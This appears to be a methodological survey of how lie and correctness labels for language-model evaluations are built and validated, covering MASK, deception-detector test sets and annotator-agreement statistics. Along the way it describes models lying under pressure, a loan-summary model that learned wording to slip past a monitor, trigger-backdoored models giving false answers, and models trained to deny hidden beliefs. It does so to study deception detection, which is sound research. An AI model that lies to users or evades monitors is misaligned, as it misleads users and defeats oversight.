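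The check also can't provide an error rate for any particular model. If the sample was spread evenly over about 30 models, each model had about five examples. Even if all five labels were right, the judge's error rate on that model could be as high as 45%. The 86.4% figure doesn't show whether the errors were mostly false accusations or missed lies. The lie rates of GPT-4o (44.5%), GPT-4.5 Preview (43.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (42.9%) are too close to rank these models with confidence. But labelling errors could explain the 36-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 only if they differed enormously between the two models.

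The other check used GPT-4o's own admissions. After each pressured reply, the researchers tried to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role, and asked whether its reply had been true. Leaving out evasions, its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. However, 67% of the remaining labels were lies, so a model that always admitted lying would have agreed with the labels that often.

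An admission is also not fully independent of the label. Once the pressure is gone, the follow-up is much like another neutral question, so a model is likely to answer it the same way. The admission does add some evidence, because it comes in the same conversation as the pressured reply, whereas the evaluators asked the neutral questions separately. But models sometimes confess to lies they haven't told. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had to discard such false confessions when they built training data from a similar follow-up question. The MASK check covered only GPT-4o.

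Neither check would reveal a lie about something other than the chosen proposition. In one example from Smith and colleagues, a church's AI assistant knows that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any. The assistant says yes, but makes up claims that the problem is minor, that it is nowhere near the sanctuary, and that a pest control company is dealing with it. The MASK label is still "honest", because the proposition was only that the staff knew about the rodents.

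Smith and colleagues compared MASK's labels with those of a judge that read the whole conversation, and found low agreement overall. When they read the disputed cases themselves, they often sided with the judge. They consider this less serious for comparing how often different models lie, which was MASK's original purpose, than for labelling individual replies. That seems right if all models embellish about equally, but a model that writes longer replies has more room for lies that the labels miss.

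### Falsehoods that may be reflexes

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted labels for testing deception detectors, methods that would reveal when an AI system is deliberately misleading people. They raise three problems with existing labels, the most basic being that a false statement can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without any idea of what they think, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. The researchers want to detect only strategic deception, like the bluff, but both kinds could look the same in a transcript.

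One example from Smith and colleagues is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but say that someone would have to investigate.

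Researchers can vary what a model's prompt suggests the reader knows, and see whether the model's false statements depend on what the reader is likely to believe. A habit probably wouldn't depend on this, just as a dog that whines to go out only because whining has worked before will probably keep whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. The test requires a separate experiment for each kind of behaviour, and few label sets come with one.

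Evaluations usually avoid the problem by ignoring intent and labelling statements that the model believes to be false. MASK more or less does this. The choice is reasonable because a strategic liar also has to say things it believes to be false. But evaluators still have to infer what the model believes, which is hard when it gives wrong answers by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers after a certain cue may believe that they are wrong, or it may have learned that the cue changes which answer is right.

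Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested models of this kind, which other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Asad and colleagues asked the models to rate how likely their answers were to be correct. Versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B triggered by female names gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. An evaluator who inferred the models' beliefs from untriggered questions would label all of these answers as lies, despite the high ratings. The ratings don't establish what the models believe either, because the same training could also have produced them.

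### Role-play

A model may also treat a pressure prompt as a request for fiction. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, then had him assure the President that every document was safe. The reply counts as a lie under MASK's rule, but it reads like a scene from a thriller, and the model may have been writing a character who lies rather than lying to the user.

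Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK, along with system prompts that developers had written for actual products, and asked whether each was one they would be likely to encounter in real use. Every model except Gemma 3 27B, an older and smaller one, rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than the developers' prompts.

The question might itself have aroused suspicion, so Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a less leading one, about what job the writer of each prompt probably had. For MASK prompts, the model very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, which it rarely did for the real prompts. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the scenarios as artificial when something draws its attention to them. It is weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, that the model had noticed while answering the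 President. Stage directions in a reply are better evidence of that, but many false replies don't contain any.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a line of fiction is a known falsehood, so labelling known falsehoods doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) resolve it by labelling a statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model believes in its default role as a helpful assistant, even if it is exactly what the model's character would believe. Under this definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it says that the government faked the Moon landing. The researchers justify the definition on safety grounds, arguing that the user reads the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it.

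This definition makes the labels much easier to assign and suits an evaluator who wants to catch false content. It is less suitable for measuring a tendency to deceive, because a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request would be labelled as lying in almost every reply, even though it has deceived nobody.

### Prompts that change the belief

MASK's neutral questions reveal a belief in one context, and the label assumes that the model still holds it in another. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is always true. They told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then kept saying it was Qwen unless they presented strong evidence against it or used prompts resembling those people use to get around a model's safety training. A MASK-style comparison would label Gemini's claim a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed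 its belief.

They considered whether Gemini was merely following its system prompt, but rejected this because the effect vanished when the prompt told the model to "pretend" to be Qwen. In that case, it said it was Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. The same request also worked almost every time with MASK prompts. The argument isn't conclusive, because a model that was only following instructions would stop pretending when told to, but might not apply a request to stop role-playing to a plain statement that it was Qwen.

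Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They excluded prompts that claimed to present new evidence, because such prompts could reasonably change a model's belief, and where possible they set the scenarios in years that the training data covered. These precautions make a change of belief less likely on questions of public fact, but asking the neutral questions separately can't reveal whether a change occurred. Asking them during the pressured conversation doesn't solve this, because a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie about its belief.

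Asad and colleagues did ask in the same context, by having three open-weight models rate the truth of their answers in the same reply. They used 334 MASK items and 300 from another deception benchmark, and the results are mildly encouraging for MASK. Under a prompt that simply asked for an answer, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash rated their answers 0.22 to 0.49 lower on average in replies that a judge had flagged as deceptive than in other replies. If the pressure had generally changed the models' beliefs, they should have rated the false claims as true. However, the judge had read the models' reasoning and would probably not have flagged a reply in which the belief had changed, because it would have looked sincere. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how often such changes happen.

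### Labels from written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it knows the user is female and should deny it, and then denies it, an evaluator can label the denial a lie with little doubt. The belief and the lie also appear in the same context, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the belief carried over from another one.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, built test models whose beliefs they could check. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as believing that the user is female but denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A model answered about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and another model made small edits to keep the answers consistent. The researchers then trained the first model on the edited answers without the system prompt, so that it would show the behaviour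 unprompted. They made 13 such models from two versions of Qwen. When they used the models to test lie detectors, they discarded any reply whose reasoning contained no clear sign of the hidden belief.

The training examples had included written reasoning, so the models could have been reciting it. To test this, Cooney and colleagues gave them new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the gender they had learned 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time. The researchers hadn't expected 100%, because a model could often answer without using the belief. An earlier test model from another group, also trained to believe that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of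 the time.

Cooney and colleagues also reviewed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the detector may be poor, or the model may not have been lying.

The gender models also show a weakness in neutral questions. If an evaluator neutrally asks one of them whether it knows the user's gender, it will usually say no, because it learned to. A procedure like MASK's would record that denial as the model's belief and label later denials honest. The French translation is better evidence of what the model believes because the model doesn't have to talk about its belief. MASK's two indirect questions serve a similar purpose, but they cover only yes-or-no propositions and still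 ask about the topic. Neutral questions work reasonably well when a prompt creates the motive to lie, since evaluators can remove the prompt, but they are unreliable when the motive comes from training.

Inferring beliefs from written reasoning has a different weakness. As Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so their set contains only lies that can be detected by reading the reasoning. This favours detectors that also use the reasoning. An LLM judge with access to it scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies judged honest. Three detectors that used the model's internal activity or word probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The judge may well be the best of the four, but the selection makes its lead larger than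 it would be on lies in general.

Smith and colleagues accept labels based on written reasoning as sound for current models, because these models struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing them down. They don't expect this to last. A more capable model might plan a lie without writing anything incriminating, and if the written reasoning is the only source of labels, the lie will be labelled "honest".

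They suggest two other sources of evidence. The first is a software agent's actions. An action that contradicts what the agent says is stronger evidence than two conflicting statements, but it can still have an innocent explanation, and an evaluator may know little about the agent's goals. The second is a game that rewards lying, which needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is probably useful, though it might have learned to recognise a role in the game that usually involves lying. The game could test a detector, but it wouldn't measure how honest a given model is.

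### Default beliefs and discarded questions

von Klinski and colleagues infer what they call a default belief from repetition. They ask each question five times in the default assistant role, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and look for a consistent answer. If consistent means that all five answers agree, a model that gives its usual answer 80% of the time would pass on about a third of such questions (0.8⁵ = 0.33). With three answers, as in MASK's neutral questions, it would pass on about half. Five samples therefore remove more unsettled beliefs, but don't remove them all. Repetition also can't show that an answer is sincere, since a model can repeat a trained denial any number of times.

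They then discard every question the assistant answers wrongly, to ensure that the model knows the fact it later contradicts. Belief and truth therefore coincide on every remaining question, so the set contains no honest mistakes and no lies that happen to be true. A detector that tracked only whether statements were true would get a perfect score on this set, but it would misclassify a model's honest mistakes as lies. Cooney and colleagues applied the same filter to their other test set, in which system prompts tell models to lie about trivia questions. MASK keeps the questions that models get wrong, so it can report accuracy and honesty separately.

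The filter also makes the questions easier. The persona dataset keeps a question only if three models all gave the right answer as assistants and the wrong one in character. This leaves 1,486 questions, many about very well-known facts, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun. Models probably hold these beliefs more firmly than most, so the results may not carry over to facts they know less well. However, the filter limits the damage from wrong reference answers. If the reference is wrong and the model is right, the filter drops the question. If both are wrong in the same way, the honesty label is still correct, because it depends only on what the model believes.

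Every honest answer in this dataset originally came from the helpful assistant and every lie from a character, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising the system prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers under the character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a detector designed by Cooney and colleagues then fell from 0.90 to 0.33, worse than guessing, while another detector stayed at about 0.90. The two had scored about equally well on the original arrangement, and the honesty labels were the same in both versions.

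### Counting unclear cases as honest

Asad and colleagues label deception with an LLM judge that receives the question, the model's reasoning, its answer and the benchmark's true answer. Their rubric has the judge identify who would be misled, what false belief the reply would create, and what evidence points to deliberate deception rather than a mistake. It also lists ten innocent explanations, including ordinary errors, open fiction, and a deceptive plan that the model considered and rejected. If the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish deception from an innocent explanation, the judge must answer "none".

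This is a sensible standard for accusing a model of deceiving people, and the judge agreed well with human annotators on which replies were deceptive. But the analysis counts "none" as not deceptive, even though under the rubric "none" means only that there wasn't enough evidence. The non-deceptive group therefore mixes honest replies, honest mistakes and cases that nobody could decide.

Using this rubric, Asad and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B was deceptive on 27% of MASK items under the prompt that simply asked for an answer. Suppose the judge flagged 27 of 100 replies as deceptive, found 50 clearly innocent and left 23 undecided. The deception rate would be 27% if the undecided replies counted as not deceptive, 35% if they were left out, and 50% if they all counted as deceptive. The published labels don't separate the undecided replies, so readers can't work out the actual range. The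 27% also can't be compared with MASK's own lie rates, because those come from different models, a different mix of scenarios and a different rule.

Another drawback of giving the judge the true answer is that these honesty labels then depend on the truth labels, which MASK's honesty labels normally don't. Under the rubric, a reply that matches the reference usually gets "none" unless it contains some other deception, so a lie that happens to match a wrong reference can go unflagged. A sincere reply that contradicts a wrong reference has more protection, because the rubric doesn't treat disagreement with the reference as proof of deception.

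Asad and colleagues could fix the larger problem with little extra work. Their judge already has to assess whether a reply is correct, mistaken or openly fictional before it answers "none". It could record which of these it chose, with "unclear" as a separate label.

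## Measuring agreement between annotators

To support their labels, people who build label sets often have two people, or a person and an LLM judge, label the same items separately, then report how often the two agree. High agreement suggests that the labelling guide is clear and that the annotators applied it carefully. It is much weaker evidence that the labels are true, because two annotators who make the same mistake also agree.

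### Four agreement statistics

Suppose annotators A and B each mark the same n answers right or wrong. Four counts describe the result completely.

| | B marks right | B marks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A marks right | a | b |
| A marks wrong | c | d |

Percent agreement, P_o, is the share of answers that get the same label from both:

P_o = (a + d) / n

Two annotators would sometimes agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, P_e, which depends on p_A and p_B, the shares of answers that A and B mark right:

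κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for anything worse. It suits two annotators who have labelled the same items. On an ordered scale, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends weighted kappa for ratings from 1 to 5:

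κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij × O_ij) / (Σ w_ij × E_ij)

Here O_ij is the share of items that A puts at level i and B at level j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty. With the common quadratic penalty, (i − j)², a two-level disagreement carries four times the penalty of a one-level disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered or unordered scales. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

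α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o = (1 / n) × Σ_u [1 / (m_u − 1)] × (sum of δ over ordered pairs of labels on item u)

D_e = [1 / (n (n − 1))] × (sum of δ over all ordered pairs of labels)

In these formulas, n is the number of labels rather than items, m_u is the number of labels on item u, and δ is the distance between two labels. For right-or-wrong labels, δ is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The formulas exclude items with only one label. In this example, three annotators labelled some of five answers.

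| Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | – |
| 3 | wrong | – | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | – | – |

Without answer 5, there are ten labels, six "right" and four "wrong". The annotators disagree only on answer 4, where four of the six ordered pairs differ. Dividing 4 by m_u − 1 gives 2, so D_o is 2/10, or 0.20. Two labels drawn at random from the ten would differ with probability (2 × 6 × 4) / (10 × 9), or 0.53. Alpha is therefore 0.625. Fleiss's kappa is an alternative when every item has the same number of labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses it for its larger group of annotators.

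Gwet's AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, with π as the average of p_A and p_B:

P_e = 2π(1 − π)

For K labels, P_e is the sum of π_k(1 − π_k) over all labels, divided by K − 1. The idea is that annotators guess only on some items, and that the more lopsided the labels are, the fewer of them were guesses. AC1 also works for more than two annotators, and a weighted version, AC2, handles ordered scales.

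### How prevalence changes kappa

These statistics can give very different results for the same percent agreement. The table shows two sets of 100 answers. In the balanced set, each annotator marks half the answers as correct, and in the skewed set, each marks 90% as correct.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark right | 45 | 85 |
| Only A marks right | 5 | 5 |
| Only B marks right | 5 | 5 |
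| Both mark wrong | 45 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Under kappa's definition, chance agreement is 50% in the balanced set and 82% in the skewed one (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement in the skewed set is therefore only 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18. Under AC1's definition, chance agreement in the skewed set is only 18%, so AC1 goes up.

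*AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this "high-agreement, low-κ paradox" in 1990, and the paradox is common in recent work. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of court decisions, two annotators gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but their weighted kappa was −0.11. If one annotator gives every item the same label, kappa is zero however often the other agrees, because P_o and P_e are then equal. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports several zeros of this kind.

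*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes. The raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and on all 14 for the second. The second zero can't be right, because kappa is 1 when raters agree on everything, or undefined (0/0) if they also gave every model the same score. The zero was probably a software default.

A low kappa on skewed data can reflect real disagreement about the rarer label as well as a flaw in the statistic, though these papers mostly treat it as only the latter. In the skewed set above, A marked ten answers wrong, and B agreed about only five of them. That is poor agreement if the evaluation is meant to find a model's errors, and an AC1 of 0.88 hides it. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) gives a real example, a yes-or-no question that annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.411 and an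 AC1 of 0.846. Those figures imply that when one annotator said yes, another said yes to the same item only about 48% of the time.

AC1 can also be high when the labels contain no information. If two annotators ignore the answers and each mark a random 90% of them as correct, they will agree on about 82%, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets were deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK instead. With two labels, PABAK is 2P_o − 1, where P_o is the raw agreement, so it adds no information. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) prefers kappa because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". Kappa is robust in the sense that an annotator can't get a high value by always choosing the common label,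 but its values aren't comparable between datasets with very different shares of wrong answers.

### Ask for the table and an interval

A reader who has the four counts doesn't need to settle this argument, because they can compute every statistic above from them. They can also see whether one annotator was stricter. Suppose A had marked all ten disputed answers in the skewed set as right and B had marked them all as wrong. Percent agreement and AC1 would be unchanged, and kappa would rise only from 0.44 to 0.46. But A would now put the model's accuracy at 95% and B at 85%, whereas both put it at 90% before.

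Agreement figures also need an interval, since they often come from small samples. A rough standard error for kappa is:

SE(κ) ≈ √(P_o × (1 − P_o) / n) / (1 − P_e)

For the 100 answers in the balanced set, this gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.92. For the skewed set, it gives 0.12 to 0.77, which is too wide to be much use. Kappa is much less precise on skewed data because it depends heavily on a handful of rare labels.

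This formula assumes that the items are independent, but answers to the same question usually aren't. Valjakka and colleagues dealt with this in the Helsinki study by resampling whole questions 1,000 times, keeping the three models' answers to each question together.

| Dataset | Doubly labelled answers | Percent agreement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 99 | 90.9% | 0.796 | 0.618–0.935 |
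| TruthfulQA | 99 | 85.9% | 0.690 | 0.544–0.816 |
| HotpotQA | 102 | 94.1% | 0.832 | 0.642–0.968 |
| All | 300 | 90.3% | 0.808 | 0.729–0.879 |

The overall figures are close to those of the balanced set above, as expected when nearly half the answers are hallucinated. Agreement looks lowest on TruthfulQA, but each dataset contributed only 33 or 34 questions and the intervals overlap widely, so Valjakka and colleagues sensibly avoid drawing strong conclusions from the differences. Their agreement table doesn't show which annotator was stricter in the 29 disagreements.

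### High agreement on wrong labels

Statisticians call measurements reliable if they are consistent with each other, and valid if they capture what they are supposed to capture. Labels can be very reliable without being valid. For example, suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of 100 answers are factually correct, but the labelling guide tells annotators to reject anything the reference answer doesn't support. The annotators could agree on every label and still reject correct answers.

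| Kind of answer | Number | Both mark right | Only A marks right | Only B marks right | Both mark wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no added detail | 40 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, with a true added detail | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Each of the two annotators has 32 of the 100 labels wrong, even though they agree on 96% of the answers and their kappa is 0.92, which almost anyone would call excellent. The model is right on 70% of the questions, but scoring it with either set of labels would give an accuracy of 38%. If a careful adjudicator settled the four disagreements correctly, 30 labels would still be wrong, and adding a third annotator with the same guide wouldn't help either.

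Something similar happened with two automatic labellers in the Helsinki study. On Mistral's 300 answers, GPT-5.4 with the support prompt marked 297 as hallucinated, and the strict entailment rule marked 289. They must therefore have agreed on at least 286 answers (95%), and their AC1 must be at least 0.95. But GPT-5.4 was wrong on 144 answers and the entailment rule on 140, judged against the human labels. Unlike in the invented example, kappa would have given some warning here, because it can't be higher than about 0.42 with such lopsided labels.

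Annotators who rely on the same source or share a misconception can agree on a wrong label, just as these problems can produce wrong reference answers. Finding such errors requires something the annotators didn't share, such as a better source, an expert, or labels made under the criterion the evaluator cares about.

### Agreement between a person and a judge

Many recent papers report agreement between one person and an LLM judge. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tested whether models answer questions about a neighbourhood from a supplied summary of map data. The models answered three questions each about places in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, the last of which had a false premise. A human annotator and Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, independently gave each of 2,203 claims one of four labels: a correct use of the summary, a misreading of it,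 correct outside knowledge, or a hallucination.

The two annotators agreed on 85.0% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.685 and an alpha of 0.684. These two statistics are usually almost identical when two annotators have similar habits and no labels are missing. When Perez merged the four labels into acceptable and wrong, agreement rose to 91.6% and kappa to 0.74, so a good part of the disagreement was about where a claim came from rather than whether it was acceptable.

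The reported 95% interval for kappa, 0.66 to 0.71, is probably too narrow. The rough formula above gives about the same interval for 2,203 independent claims, but these claims came from at most 48 conversations. An annotator's view of a model's early mistake will probably affect how they label several later claims in the same conversation. For example, 51 of the 330 disagreements were about conclusions that a model had drawn from an earlier false claim. The human counted these as misreadings, while the judge assessed each conclusion separately from the earlier claim and accepted it.

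The judge chose the more severe label in 65% of the disagreements, and Perez advises readers to account for its strictness when they look at absolute error rates. It's less clear which way they should adjust. In 88 disagreements the human credited the summary and the judge credited outside knowledge, which doesn't change the error rate because both labels are acceptable. Another 44 don't change it either, because the human saw a misreading and the judge saw a hallucination, and both are errors. The judge was more lenient in the 51 disagreements about conclusions, which do affect the error rate. The full four-by-four table would show the net effect, and anyone can build it from the two sets of labels Perez released.

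Perez also found that the models' error rates under the two sets of labels had a rank correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that the judge ranks the models much as the human did. It isn't evidence that the rates themselves match, because a judge that added ten points to every model's error rate would still produce a rank correlation of 1.

With only one human annotator, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the judge's errors. A kappa of 0.685 would be disappointing if two people reached 0.95 on the same claims, but close to the best we could expect if they reached 0.70. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, provides this comparison using quadratic weighted kappa.

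| What the annotators rated | Two human experts | LLM judge and adjudicated expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of the simulated investor | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Realism of the simulated investor | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Adviser's compliance with rules | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Adviser's accuracy | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Adviser's personalisation | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Gong and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with the experts as consistent, but its 0.77 on accuracy is well below the experts' agreement with each other, though it would look respectable without that comparison. The two columns aren't quite comparable, because the human column measures agreement between two individual sets of ratings, while the judge column measures the judge's agreement with ratings the experts had already corrected. Adjudication removes some human mistakes, which tends to favour the judge and may help explain why it scored higher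 on logic than the experts did.

### Replacing a language model with a person

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked at 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, had gone along with a planted falsehood. They removed an internal signal associated with the falsehood and had the model answer again. Two annotators labeled each new answer as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct.

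One of the original annotators was a language model. Davide and Collovà replaced it with a person after noticing that it had used only three of the five labels in fifty judgements. The table shows kappa before and after the change.

| Labels compared | Human and language model | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected or not | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| All five levels | 0.42 | 0.54 |

One sentence in the paper gives the last figure as 0.45, but the abstract, the appendix and several other passages give 0.54, which also fits the published labels. The two humans chose the same level 68% of the time. If each used the levels about as often as they appear in the final labels, they would agree by chance about 31% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.54.

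Twenty-five answers are too few to show that a language model agrees with people better than they agree with each other on the simple question, and worse on the detailed one. The two humans counted 13 and 11 corrections and agreed on 21 of the 25 answers, so both must have seen a correction in 10 answers, one annotator alone in 3, the other alone in 1, and neither in 11. Those four disagreements give a kappa of 0.68, and a kappa of 0.76 corresponds to about three, so the difference is probably one answer. The rough 95% interval around 0.68 runs from 0.40 to 0.97.

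The rise on the five-level scale is also within the margin of error. The unused labels are a better reason for replacing the model, but not a decisive one, since only three of the 25 answers ended up as "degraded". Replacing the model did not change the main result, because the final labels showed the same eleven corrections in both rounds. Davide and Collovà sensibly base their conclusions only on whether an answer was corrected.

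### What to report

Agreement figures should be based on the labels annotators chose before adjudication. Once annotators have discussed their differences and settled on one label, their labels match even if the guide was vague. Davide and Collovà, Valjakka and colleagues, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* all report pre-adjudication agreement.

A pooled figure can hide low agreement on the labels that matter most. Perez's pooled kappa is 0.685, but kappa is only 0.50 for the false-premise question about Paris, which tests one of the behaviours the benchmark was designed to measure. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, which assesses replies to users showing signs of psychosis, agreement between individual judges and the human consensus averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. Evaluators should therefore report agreement for each dataset and each answering model, with intervals,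 even though some will be wide.

The doubly labelled items should be a random subset of those the evaluation scores. Adding easy items can raise the agreement figures without any change in how the annotators label. The Minerva-7B study also had 25 answers from a control condition, all of which ended up labelled "unchanged". If the two humans agreed that none of these was a correction, pooling them with the main 25 would have raised agreement from 84% to 92% and kappa from 0.68 to 0.78. Davide and Collovà reported the lower figures, which cover the answers their result depends on.

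It's safer to remove other annotators' labels and the judge's from an annotator's file than to ask the annotator to ignore them. The outside annotator in the Minerva-7B study worked from a form that omitted the experimental condition and the automatic verdict, and Perez replaced the models' names with codes before giving the models' answers to the judge.

Evaluators should also measure the reliability of the labels they use. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.571, below the level usually considered reliable. But the analysis used panel averages, which had an estimated reliability of 0.802. The lower figure would apply to a benchmark that kept only one annotator's grades.

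Finally, a kappa value is more useful than an adjective describing it. *AdversaBench* describes kappas between 0.6 and 0.8 as moderate, while *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* calls 0.68 substantial and 0.56 moderate. A reader can't tell from either word whether the annotators disagreed about the incorrect answers, or whether one of them was consistently stricter.

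## Combining labels and handling disputed items

An evaluation needs one gold label per answer, but careful builders collect labels from two or more annotators. They can take the majority, ask an expert to settle disagreements, or fit a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator errs. These methods work well when annotators make mistakes independently, but none can detect a mistake that every annotator shares.

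### Majority vote

Suppose three annotators each label 85% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 61.4% of the answers (0.85³), and exactly two are right on another 32.5% (3 × 0.85² × 0.15). The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time.

If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 85% of the time, and the second and third annotators add nothing. Real annotators usually fall somewhere between this and full independence. Suppose misleading sources cause all three to err on 10% of the answers, and their other mistakes are independent. Each annotator is still right 85% of the time, but the majority is right on only 89% of the answers, and adding more annotators who use those sources cannot raise this above 90%. Unanimous labels also become much less reliable, with about 12% of them wrong, compared with about 0.5%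 when all mistakes are independent.

LLM judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The nine models' majority vote matched it on 72.0% of the items, barely better than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted a match of about 94%. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those.

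One way to express this loss is the effective number of judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible answers, but that can't explain most of the result. The effective number was still only 2.7 on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and it was 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

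Using judges from different companies doesn't prevent shared mistakes either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number of judges rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right on only 91.5% of the pairs. The effective number is therefore useful for detecting shared mistakes, but a poor guide to which panel is most accurate.

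### Expert adjudication

With right-or-wrong labels, a third annotator needs to label only the answers the first two disagree on. If the third is as accurate as the others, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. In the independent example, the first two disagree on 25.5% of the answers, so this saves about three-quarters of the third annotator's work.

An expert can settle disagreements more accurately. If the expert gets 95% of them right, the final labels are correct for 96.5% of the answers, though the 95% may be optimistic because disputed answers tend to be difficult. But the expert never sees the 2.25% of answers that both annotators got wrong. When misleading sources cause shared mistakes on 10% of the answers, that share rises to just over 10%, and even a perfect expert can't bring the labels above 90% accuracy. So it is worth sending the expert some of the answers the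 annotators agreed on as well.

Experts make mistakes too. In their work on medical diagnosis, Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because that assumption biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. Suppose an LLM judge is right 90% of the time, the expert is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 86% of the answers, so an evaluator who trusts the expert completely will underestimate the judge's accuracy by four points. If the judge and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, the judge can look more accurate than it is.

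### The Dawid-Skene method

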